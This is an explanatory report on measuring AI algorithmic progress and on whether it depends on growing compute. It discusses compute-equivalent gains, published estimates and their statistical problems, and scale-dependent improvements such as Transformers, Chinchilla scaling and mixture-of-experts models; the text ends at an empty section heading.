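# Can AI algorithms keep improving without growing compute?

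## What algorithmic progress is and where compute enters it

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, which a computer sets by processing large amounts of data. These systems have improved since about 2012 because developers have used far more calculation, or "compute", on each one and have found methods and data that get better results from the same amount of compute. Researchers call the gains from methods and data "algorithmic progress".

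AI algorithms have improved while compute has grown for over a decade, so nobody has directly observed how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing. Forecasts of AI and proposals to govern it by controlling hardware both depend on the answer.

The term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading because it covers better data, such as a cleaner set of training texts, as well as better network designs. Anson Ho, in a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, prefers "software progress" for this reason. Where the distinction matters, this report uses "data" for the training material and "model recipe" for everything else about the method.

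### Training runs, loss and compute-equivalent gain

A training run is the process that sets one model's parameters. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures hardware speed in operations per second.

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Their training compute, C, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

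Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to the size of the model, the data or the training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a version that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

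L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset were, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, and the exponents set how quickly. With β = 0.37, ten times as much data cuts the last term to about 43% of its previous value.

Suppose an old method needs 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 1 × 10²¹. The new method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, so it has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. "Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by this gain. A developer who adopts the new method and still uses 3 × 10²¹ FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10²¹, and should match the old method's performance with that much compute.

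That last step holds only if the gain is still 3 at the larger budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C), where training with the new method on C/f(C) operations matches training with the old one on C. An improvement is scale-invariant if f is constant and scale-dependent if f changes with C. The paper's experiments suggest that the largest gains of the past decade were scale-dependent.

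Some engineering work falls outside the measure. A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. Counting this recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and also counting the new chips, would count the same improvement twice. Counting only the operations actually performed avoids the problem. The essay also lists changes that can't naturally be expressed as compute savings, such as the ability to handle images or use software tools.

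### Three uses of compute

Developers use compute for experiments, training and inference. Experimental compute goes into trial runs used to find and test ideas, including ideas that fail. Training compute goes into the run that produces a given model. Inference compute goes into running finished models, including any that do research.

Compute-equivalent gain measures only training compute. A gain of 3 doesn't show how many failed trials came before it, and it may require more compute at inference. For example, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Aaron Scher compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model that came out about seven and a half months later and reasons at length before it answers. The newer model scored higher with about one-eleventh of the training compute (about 7.8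 × 10²³ FLOP, against 8.6 × 10²⁴ for the older one with an allowance for fine-tuning). On the same tests, however, the newer model produced about 60 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimates that the tests cost roughly $38, compared with $3.40.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that algorithmic progress "depends on compute" can mean at least four things.

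- Does discovery need compute? Researchers may need many trial runs to come across a good idea, or they may reach it by reasoning and a few small tests.
- Does checking need large runs? An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, in which case only an expensive run can settle the matter.
- Does the benefit depend on scale? Developers may know that a method works and still gain little from it unless their training runs are large.
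- Can researchers replace experiments? More people, or AI systems that do research, might make up for fewer trial runs by choosing them better.

A single episode can involve several of these. Until 2022, many developers followed a scaling rule that gave their models too little data for their size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers two reasons why the correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, took years to appear: the error hardly mattered until runs became very large, and exposing it required a costly series of large runs. If the first reason fully explains the delay, developers with small budgets lost nothing by not knowing about the error, but if the second does, they missed an improvement they could have used.

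Ho gives a related example in a newsletter post for Epoch AI. Training on human feedback and training for step-by-step reasoning would plausibly have been wasted effort on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, though people could have thought of both by then. Showing that such a method works, and benefiting from it, may take a lot of compute even if thinking of it takes almost none.

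### What it means for compute to stop growing

The phrase "without growing compute" also needs a careful definition. Suppose a developer's chips together perform 10²⁰ useful operations per second, or about 3.2 × 10²⁷ in a year.

With a constant stock of chips ("fixed hardware"), the developer can still perform 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations every year, but must divide them among experiments, training and inference. Individual runs can grow for a while, since a two-year run on all the chips can be twice as large as a one-year run, but trial runs would have to wait.

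A cap on the size of a single run, by contrast, doesn't limit a developer's total compute. At a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same developer could complete 32 full-sized runs a year, or a very large number of small trials, and could buy more chips for more of either. The cap would rule out only improvements that need a larger run to be useful.

A cap on total operations is more restrictive in the long run than either of the others, because every trial, including every failure, permanently uses up part of the budget.

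### How fast algorithmic progress has been

The first estimates measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented 15 open-source image classifiers in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, that amounts to a doubling of effective compute every 16 months. The result depends on the performance level chosen. Newer methods look unimportant if an old method can reach that level with somewhat more compute, but they seem to explain everything if the level is so high that the old method may never reach it with any realistic amount of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the choice of level could shift the estimated pace by about a factor of ten.

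For language models, the historical baseline is a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sources of test text, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. They fitted the scaling law above to these results, but replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow exponentially with the calendar year even when the real quantities stay the same. The growth rate that fits best is their estimate of algorithmic progress. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a reduction by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3.

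Compounded from 2014 to 2023, this gives the well-known figure of a 22,000-fold gain, which later writers often attach to 2012–2023, the span of the whole dataset. Ho and colleagues call it a naive extrapolation, and they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so on a logarithmic scale algorithms contributed somewhat over a third of the growth in effective compute. The work covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, and not later phases such as training for reasoning.

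Newer estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single scale of capability. They relate each model's position C on that scale to its training compute F by C = k log F + b, where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the model's methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a recipe and differ in size, and got an average of 0.168. With that value, b rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6, which is how much the compute needed for a given capability fell each year.

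Scher measures something slightly different, which he calls catch-up progress: how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls once some model has reached it. Frontier progress is the increase in the best achievable capability that better methods bring for a given growth in compute. Catch-up can be faster, because later developers know that the level is attainable and can learn from the model that got there first. For each capability level, Scher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell by a median of 16x a year, and by 57x a year in his weighted average.

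| Estimate | Scope | Annual factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3x | 1.8–6.3x as published; 1.5–64x after an update of the data (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Many benchmarks | 6x | 1–50x across Llama generations |
| Same paper, k from all models | Many benchmarks | 2.7x | 1.1–6.5x (95%) |
| Same paper, simple regression on compute and date | Many benchmarks | 20x | 7–40x (95%) |
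| Same paper, direct comparison | Many benchmarks | 10x (median) | 2–400x (range of results) |
| Scher, 2025 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x (median), 57x (weighted mean) | overall judgement 20x, 2–200x (80%) |
| Ho for Epoch AI | All training, personal judgement | 10x | 2–50x (80%) |

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 paper, objected to Scher's method in a public exchange. He thought it was unreliable because the slopes for individual capability levels ranged from barely above 1x a year to tens of thousands. He also suspected that the result was due to two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16x and an average of 44x, and Shah withdrew that part of the criticism. He still thought the figures were too high, partly because newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks and partly because reasoning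 models shift compute from training to inference. But he agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up progress. That conclusion seems safe to accept, but the 60x in Scher's title does not, since it rests on subjective weights and a few very steep slopes.

None of these numbers is an estimate of progress on fixed hardware. Ho and colleagues calculate in the 2025 paper that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute were fixed, compared with 0.55 for frontier models overall. But their data come from years in which laboratories kept adding chips and could run more and more experiments. The 0.3 figure therefore better describes progress under a limit on the size of training runs than progress with a constant stock of chips.

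### Why the fits cannot cleanly separate time from compute

All of these estimates rely on models that companies chose to build and release. Later models usually had better methods and more training compute, so researchers have to estimate statistically how much each contributed to the improvement.

In the capability formula, if log F rises by g each year and b rises by a, capability rises by kg + a each year. Data from models on the trend determine only that sum, so a high k with a low a fits as well as a low k with a high a. In the 2025 estimates, the Llama 3.1 models give k = 0.12, from which Ho and colleagues infer that b rose by 0.40 a year and that compute requirements fell about 20-fold. A line through all their models gives k = 0.22, a rise in b of 0.21, and a 2.7-fold fall in compute requirements. If frontier training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year (g ≈ 1.5), both sets of estimates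 imply that capability rose by roughly 0.55 units a year.

Only models off the trend can break the tie, meaning recent ones trained with little compute or old ones trained with a lot. Small recent models are common, but nobody in 2014 trained a language model with 2023 levels of compute. Using model families is an attempt to get around this, but k is then estimated from twelve models, which is the main reason the interval runs from 1x to 50x.

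Measured algorithmic "progress per year" can include gains that appear only because training runs grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a thought experiment in which the field switches in 2018 from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and then changes only the size of its training runs until 2025. If the transformer's advantage were ten times larger at the 2025 scale than at the 2018 scale, a trend fitted over time would show a further tenfold algorithmic gain, even though no one had improved an algorithm since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year, steadily enough that a trend in compute could be mistaken for a trend over time.

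The data do not rule out gains that vary with scale. In 2024, Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their model that allow this, with scaling exponents that differ or change over the years. These versions explained between 88% and 91% of the variation in held-out results, compared with about 91% for the version they preferred. For the 2025 paper, they had too few frontier models at widely different scales to test whether gains depend on scale, and assumed that they do not.

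### Differences between laboratories

Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a separate problem with the 2024 fit. In that fit, method quality depends only on the date, which implies that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. That is clearly false, and the differences can distort the result because companies choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

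The distortion could make the estimate of algorithmic progress too low or too high. If the companies with the largest datasets also have the best methods, some of the gains from those methods are attributed to data, and the estimate is too low. It is too high if companies with better methods can lead the market without huge datasets while weaker rivals compensate with scale, because data then looks less useful than it is. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, Whitfill recovered an estimate of 16.5% when method quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns that the exact size of these errors depends on how much he let companies differ.

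The 2024 fit may overstate progress in data efficiency. It gave a value of about 0.04 for β, the exponent on data in the scaling law, which would mean that ten times more data removes only 9% of the data term. Experiments that hold the method constant give a β of around 0.37. The rate of progress in data efficiency is estimated by dividing by β, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. The annual gain depends exponentially on this rate, so if the same factor applied to the whole estimate, a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 13% a year.

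Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Ho concedes in his post for Epoch AI that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still believes in several-fold gains a year because different methods, company statements and individual comparisons of models all support them. But Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate from released models, so this agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or using an outside event that changed companies' compute without changing their methods.

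### Distilled models and their teachers

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Compute estimates normally count the student's training run and leave out the teacher's. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and used about 3% of the compute of BERT's original training. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold if only the student's run is counted, but anyone without BERT would have had to train it first. Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, raises the same problem, though the other model's compute is harder to see.

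In 2025, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis for this reason. They acknowledge that they could not reliably identify these models, because companies rarely disclose how they made a model. Even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model of its time, may have been partly distilled from the larger GPT-4.5. When they put the known distilled models back in, the estimate fell only from about 6x to 5x a year. That is mildly reassuring, but both versions of the dataset would include any distilled models that companies had not disclosed.

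Scher thinks excluding help from existing models is wrong in principle, at least for catch-up progress. Existing models will by default help to train later ones, so any measure of how much compute a latecomer needs to reach a known level of capability should include that help. He allows for exceptions where companies restrict access to their models.

Both positions are partly right for a world with fixed hardware. Developers could keep using existing teachers to distill their abilities into students that need less compute. But as Ho points out for Epoch AI, if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce its result with less compute without making higher capabilities reachable at the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

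## Improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run

Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress runs at 10x a year. At that rate, language models would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs aren't very different. One explanation for such a large gain is that a few improvements became more valuable as training runs grew. Researchers can test this by comparing old and new methods in training runs of several sizes.

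### How a gain can grow with compute

A method's reducible loss is its loss minus E, the part that no model can remove. Suppose reducible loss falls with training compute C as a·C^(−α) under an old method and as b·C^(−β) under a new one. On a graph with logarithmic axes, these are straight lines with slopes −α and −β.

To find the compute-equivalent gain f, set the new method's reducible loss at C/f equal to the old method's at C:

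b·(C/f)^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the lines are parallel, so the gain is constant and the improvement is called scale-invariant. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with C for as long as both power laws hold.

With α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, for example, the exponent of C is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the budget rises from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, the gain rises by a factor of (10⁵)^0.2 = 10. A method that cut compute threefold at the smaller budget would cut it thirtyfold at the larger one.

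This calculation starts from the old method's budget. Alternatively, we can start from the new model's budget, C, and ask how much compute the old method would need to match the new model. The gain is then (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1), which, with the same two exponents, grows about 18-fold as C increases by five orders of magnitude. This version gives larger estimates of the gain, and it relies on the old method's curve at budgets well beyond the new model's.

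When the exponent is small, a small difference in loss also corresponds to a large difference in compute. With β = 0.10, a twofold gain lowers the reducible loss by only 7%.

### What most changes since 2017 were worth

Gundlach and colleagues first measured individual improvements with ablations, experiments that remove one component to see how much worse a system gets. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that loss because it was the lowest that every version could reach.

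| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Activation function (the non-linear step inside a layer): GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Encoding of token order: sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44x |
| Normalisation (rescaling signals between layers): after each block to before it | 1.87x |
| Normalisation: LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09x |
| Learning-rate schedule (how the size of updates changes during training): three common types | differences under 5% |
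| Optimiser (the rule for updating parameters): SGD to AdamW | 1.67x |

Researchers often assume that such gains multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold improvement together give a sixfold one. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with older versions of the activation function, order encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule together. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one. They measured a gain of 1.33x, or 2.7x when they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves.

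Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall over the whole period. Their modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, but multiplying the separately measured gains gives a factor of 21.7. They suspect that the parts of a modern model depend on each other, so that an old part does more damage in a new design than it did in the old one, where the other parts suited it. Multiplying separately measured gains therefore tends to overstate the total improvement.

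Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the paper uses estimates from other studies: about 2x for mixture-of-experts models, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenisers. Including these brings the total to about 76x. The 22,000-fold estimate from Ho and colleagues is about 290 times as large.

### LSTMs against Transformers

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues looked for gains that grow with compute, starting with the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, while a Transformer can access those tokens directly.

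The researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes on the same web text, with the same tokeniser, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. The researchers subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each compute budget from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

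| Method | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The two Transformers have almost parallel lines, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the component changes since 2017 as scale-invariant. They also found little difference in slope between Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW. The LSTM's line is clearly flatter. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. If the lines continue to the compute budgets of 2017, the gain from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer is about 77x at that scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated the gain at 60x, and a 2025 study by Sanderson and colleagues put it at 20–50x at around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

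The LSTM has the smaller coefficient, so the two lines must cross. According to the published fits, they cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. This is far outside the range of the fits and shouldn't be taken literally, but it illustrates why a scale-dependent improvement can be hard to spot in small experiments.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The move to Chinchilla scaling became more valuable with compute for a different reason: the older rule strayed further from the best allocation as budgets grew. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published that rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It puts most additional compute into larger models, with the number of parameters N and training tokens D growing as

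N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27

Under the Chinchilla formula, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) grow at similar rates as compute increases. At 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, the Chinchilla formula gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

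To calculate the gain, they assume that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct. They work out the loss that Kaplan's allocation would reach with C operations, and then how much compute the better allocation would need for the same loss. Dividing the first budget by the second gives

M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ · C · (28737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

The two terms in the brackets are the reducible losses due to limited model size and limited data. Under Kaplan's rule, the data term falls slowly, as C^(−0.0756), and dominates at large budgets. With the better allocation, the total reducible loss falls about twice as fast, roughly as C^(−0.154).

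The formula gives a gain of almost exactly 1x at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the two rules nearly agree. The gain is 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 7x at 10²³ and about 46x at 10²⁵.

Kaplan's team made the error partly because they worked with small models and left embedding parameters, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, out of their parameter counts. These make up a large share of a small model, and the share shrinks as models grow. Experiments with two-layer Transformers in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) support the view that this omission explains much of the discrepancy.

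Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which allocation rule many developers followed. The calculation therefore gives the gain for a developer who followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and the field as a whole may have gained a different amount.

### The reconstructed total

To estimate progress over time from these curves, Gundlach and colleagues take each year's training budget from a trend for notable models, in which compute grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023. At the 2023 budget, switching from LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan's allocation gives a 352x efficiency gain, and changing to Chinchilla scaling gives 3.7x. The other changes give about 2.6x, including the 2x assumed for mixture-of-experts models. All these changes together give 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year since 2012.

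Because gains multiply, it makes sense to divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, where they add. On that scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total and Chinchilla scaling for about 16%, so two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. The estimate from Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times larger than the reconstructed total. Better data, better tokenisers and many small improvements might explain the difference, or the fitted slopes might be slightly wrong.

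At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, which would make hardware about 32 times more efficient in ten years if performance doubled every two years. On these figures, a developer who trained only very small models would have gained less over a decade from better algorithms than from better chips.

The 88% share overstates how much of the total gain depended on growing compute. It covers the two improvements whose gains grow with compute, but includes the part of their benefit that was already available at small budgets. Comparing the total gains at the two budgets gives a better estimate. The gain rises from about 20x at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 3,360x at the 2023 budget, a factor of 168, or roughly 63% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 37% would have been available without exceeding 10¹⁶ FLOP.

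Older figures from this paper are still in circulation. The first version gave a total gain of 6,930x, with close to 90% of the logarithmic gain coming from scale-dependent changes. The latest version gives 3,360x and 88%, but the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning still has the old numbers. Ho's post for Epoch AI also relies on the first version and puts the gain at over 20,000x for a budget of 10²³ FLOP. The revision didn't change the main conclusion, but it cut the total by about half, which is a reason not to rely on the exact total.

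### Progress relative to what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a hypothetical series of Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design and differ only in training budget, which grows in line with the historical trend.

How fast the efficiency of these models grows depends on which design they are compared with. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two designs widens as training budgets rise. The paper assumes they have a constant 2x advantage over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, so their annual growth against that baseline is zero.

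At a constant training budget, the Transformer would keep its advantage over the LSTM, but the advantage would stop growing. A high rate of progress relative to an old baseline therefore doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve without growing compute, or that today's methods will soon look inefficient.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the first version of the paper to quantify the difference. It compares a gain of 21,400x from 2017 to 2025 along the historical path of rising budgets (doubling about every 7 months) with 155x at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP (doubling about every 13 months). Almost all of the 155x comes from the original switch to Transformers, and without that switch the doubling time at 10¹⁸ FLOP would be much longer.

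These figures need updating for the revised paper, and the result would differ at any other constant budget. But the comparison is more useful than a single annual rate for judging whether algorithms can improve without growing compute, because it separates the gains a developer got at a fixed budget from the gains that required growing budgets.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments are much smaller than the models whose history they are meant to explain. Ho describes the first version as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. He adds that Hans Gundlach said the project was short of compute.

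The LSTM estimate extrapolates even further. The published coefficients roughly reproduce the paper's 2023 figure only if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the Transformer's budget. An LSTM would then need about 1,300 times as much compute, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to match it. The largest LSTM in the study had 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, which takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The estimate therefore assumes that the LSTM's power law holds for another eight orders of magnitude of compute. Even the 29x gain seems to involve some extrapolation, since the LSTM's fitted line reaches the loss used for that comparison at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

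Over such distances, small errors in slope have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% wider and 25% narrower. The total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x when they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, and from 17x to 2.16 million when they kept the coefficients unchanged instead. The second test is less informative because it also alters the losses within the measured range. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

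An error of 25% in the gap between the exponents is quite plausible, because the gap is only 0.026 and a quarter of that is 0.0065. The paper gives a statistical uncertainty of at most 0.001 for each exponent, but this covers only how well the line fits the points. Estimates for Transformers alone vary much more between studies. Porian and colleagues found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106 with the same tokeniser and slightly different data. The Chinchilla paper found 0.154 with a different tokeniser and dataset, and the small two-layer models in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* gave 0.212. Testing both designs in one set-up removes some of this variation, but one design may still be better tuned than the other.

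Tuning is more of a worry for the LSTM, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues made some effort to make the comparison fair. They left out dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, after finding that this lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But they gave the LSTM a single layer at every size, while the Transformers became deeper as they grew. Two layers did worse at every size they tested, which justifies the choice for small models, but we can infer little from this about how someone would build an LSTM with a training budget of 10²⁵ FLOP.

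Some independent evidence supports the difference in slope. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also scale more steeply than LSTMs in models of speech sounds. But other studies, including one of machine translation, found that changing the architecture hardly affected the scaling exponent.

The result also depends on the LSTM's design. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a redesigned LSTM reached a lower training loss than Transformers for the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately chose a design that was available in 2012, so this finding doesn't contradict the historical account. But it suggests that the flatter slope belongs to that older design rather than to every network that reads text one token at a time.

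The claim that the other improvements are scale-invariant is also only approximate. Extrapolating the published fits for the two Transformers gives the modern version an advantage that grows from about 1.1x at 10¹⁶ FLOP to about 2x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The fits' exponents differ by 0.004, which may well be an artefact of tuning, but this difference has a noticeable effect over six orders of magnitude of compute.

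Finally, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and their total leaves out gains from data. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his post even though training compute grew little. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that improvement, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

Together, the experiments give fairly good evidence that switching to Transformers helped more in larger training runs, at least within the range they cover. The argument that the benefit of Chinchilla scaling also grows with the size of the run is strong, because it follows from a widely used scaling law. The 3,360x total is much less certain and could easily be several times too high or too low.

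### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models may provide another large gain that depends on scale. In a dense Transformer, every token passes through the same large blocks of parameters. An MoE model replaces each block with many alternatives, called experts, and a small "router" sends each token to one or a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters while using roughly the same number of operations per token. The parameters it uses for a given token are called its "active" parameters.

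Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a constant 2x gain, based on earlier comparisons. They say they are uncertain about it and leave a proper study to future work. Forethought argues that they have understated their case, because later studies found larger gains that increase with compute.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) predicts that a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP will match a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Beyond 10²⁵ FLOP, the predicted gain exceeds 40x. These predictions come from a scaling law fitted to over 100 experiments, with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters trained on 16 to 130 billion tokens. The experiments also varied the size of the experts, since many small experts allow a finer match between tokens and parameters than a few large ones.

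The larger figure is again an extrapolation. Only about one in 43 parameters was active in these models, so even the largest, trained on the most tokens, would have used no more than about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With expert size held constant, the published coefficients also imply very similar slopes, with reducible loss falling roughly as C^(−0.0645) for MoE models and C^(−0.0633) for dense ones. Most of the estimated advantage is therefore already present at 10²⁰ FLOP, and its growth depends on a small difference between fitted exponents. The estimate of irreducible loss, 0.47, is also unusually low (Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9, for different data and tokens), and a different value would change the extrapolation.

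*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) gives a lower estimate from a larger set of experiments. The researchers trained over 300 models and fitted a law for the advantage of MoE over dense models. They then used the law to design a larger model, with 17.5 billion parameters, which was more than 7 times as efficient as its dense equivalent, as predicted. This test makes the result stronger evidence than a fitted curve alone. Forethought reports that the gain in this study also increases with compute, and that the 7x figure applies at about 10²² FLOP.

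Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, also found that the savings increase with model size and the number of experts. They ran over 280 experiments with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. They also found that MoE models need a different balance between size and data than dense models. At 10²¹ FLOP, the best dense model has 5.7 billion parameters and 29.3 billion training tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has half as many active parameters and twice as many tokens.

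This difference helps explain why *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), by Aidan Clark and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion, that the benefit of experts shrinks as models grow. Clark's team still expected some benefit to remain beyond 900 billion parameters. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the benefit shrank because Clark's team based their scaling law on a constant 130 billion training tokens. This left the larger models with too little data, which hurts MoE models more than dense ones. When Krajewski and colleagues let the amount of data grow with the budget, the advantage of MoE increased. So whether an improvement looks better or worse with scale can depend on whether researchers adjust the rest of the training recipe. Comparisons that give MoE and dense models the same ratio of tokens to parameters will tend to understate the gain, which may partly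 account for the low estimates behind the 2x figure.

It is unclear whether MoE changes the exponent of the scaling law or mainly its constant. The theoretical analysis in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant, so most of the gain would be the same at every scale. The nearly equal slopes in Krajewski's experiments would be consistent with this.

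If the gain from MoE at the 2023 budget was 7x instead of 2x, the total that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed would rise from 3,360x to about 11,800x. Scale-dependent improvements, including MoE, would then account for about 97% of the total on a logarithmic scale. With a gain of 20x, the total would be over 33,000x, which is more than Ho and colleagues estimated for all improvements together. These totals are probably too high, because they assume that gains multiply, and in the ablations they didn't.

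A growing MoE gain would also change the result for the imagined series of models. If the gain doubled from 20x to 40x over five orders of magnitude of training compute, and compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the gain would rise by about 9% a year. The series would then show slow progress over dense Transformers instead of none.

The compute savings also depend on memory, because all of a model's experts must fit in memory even though each token uses only a few. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated that for a training budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, a dense model is best if the finished model must fit on one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. With eight such chips, a model with 16 experts is best.

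## Gains from better data and reinforcement learning

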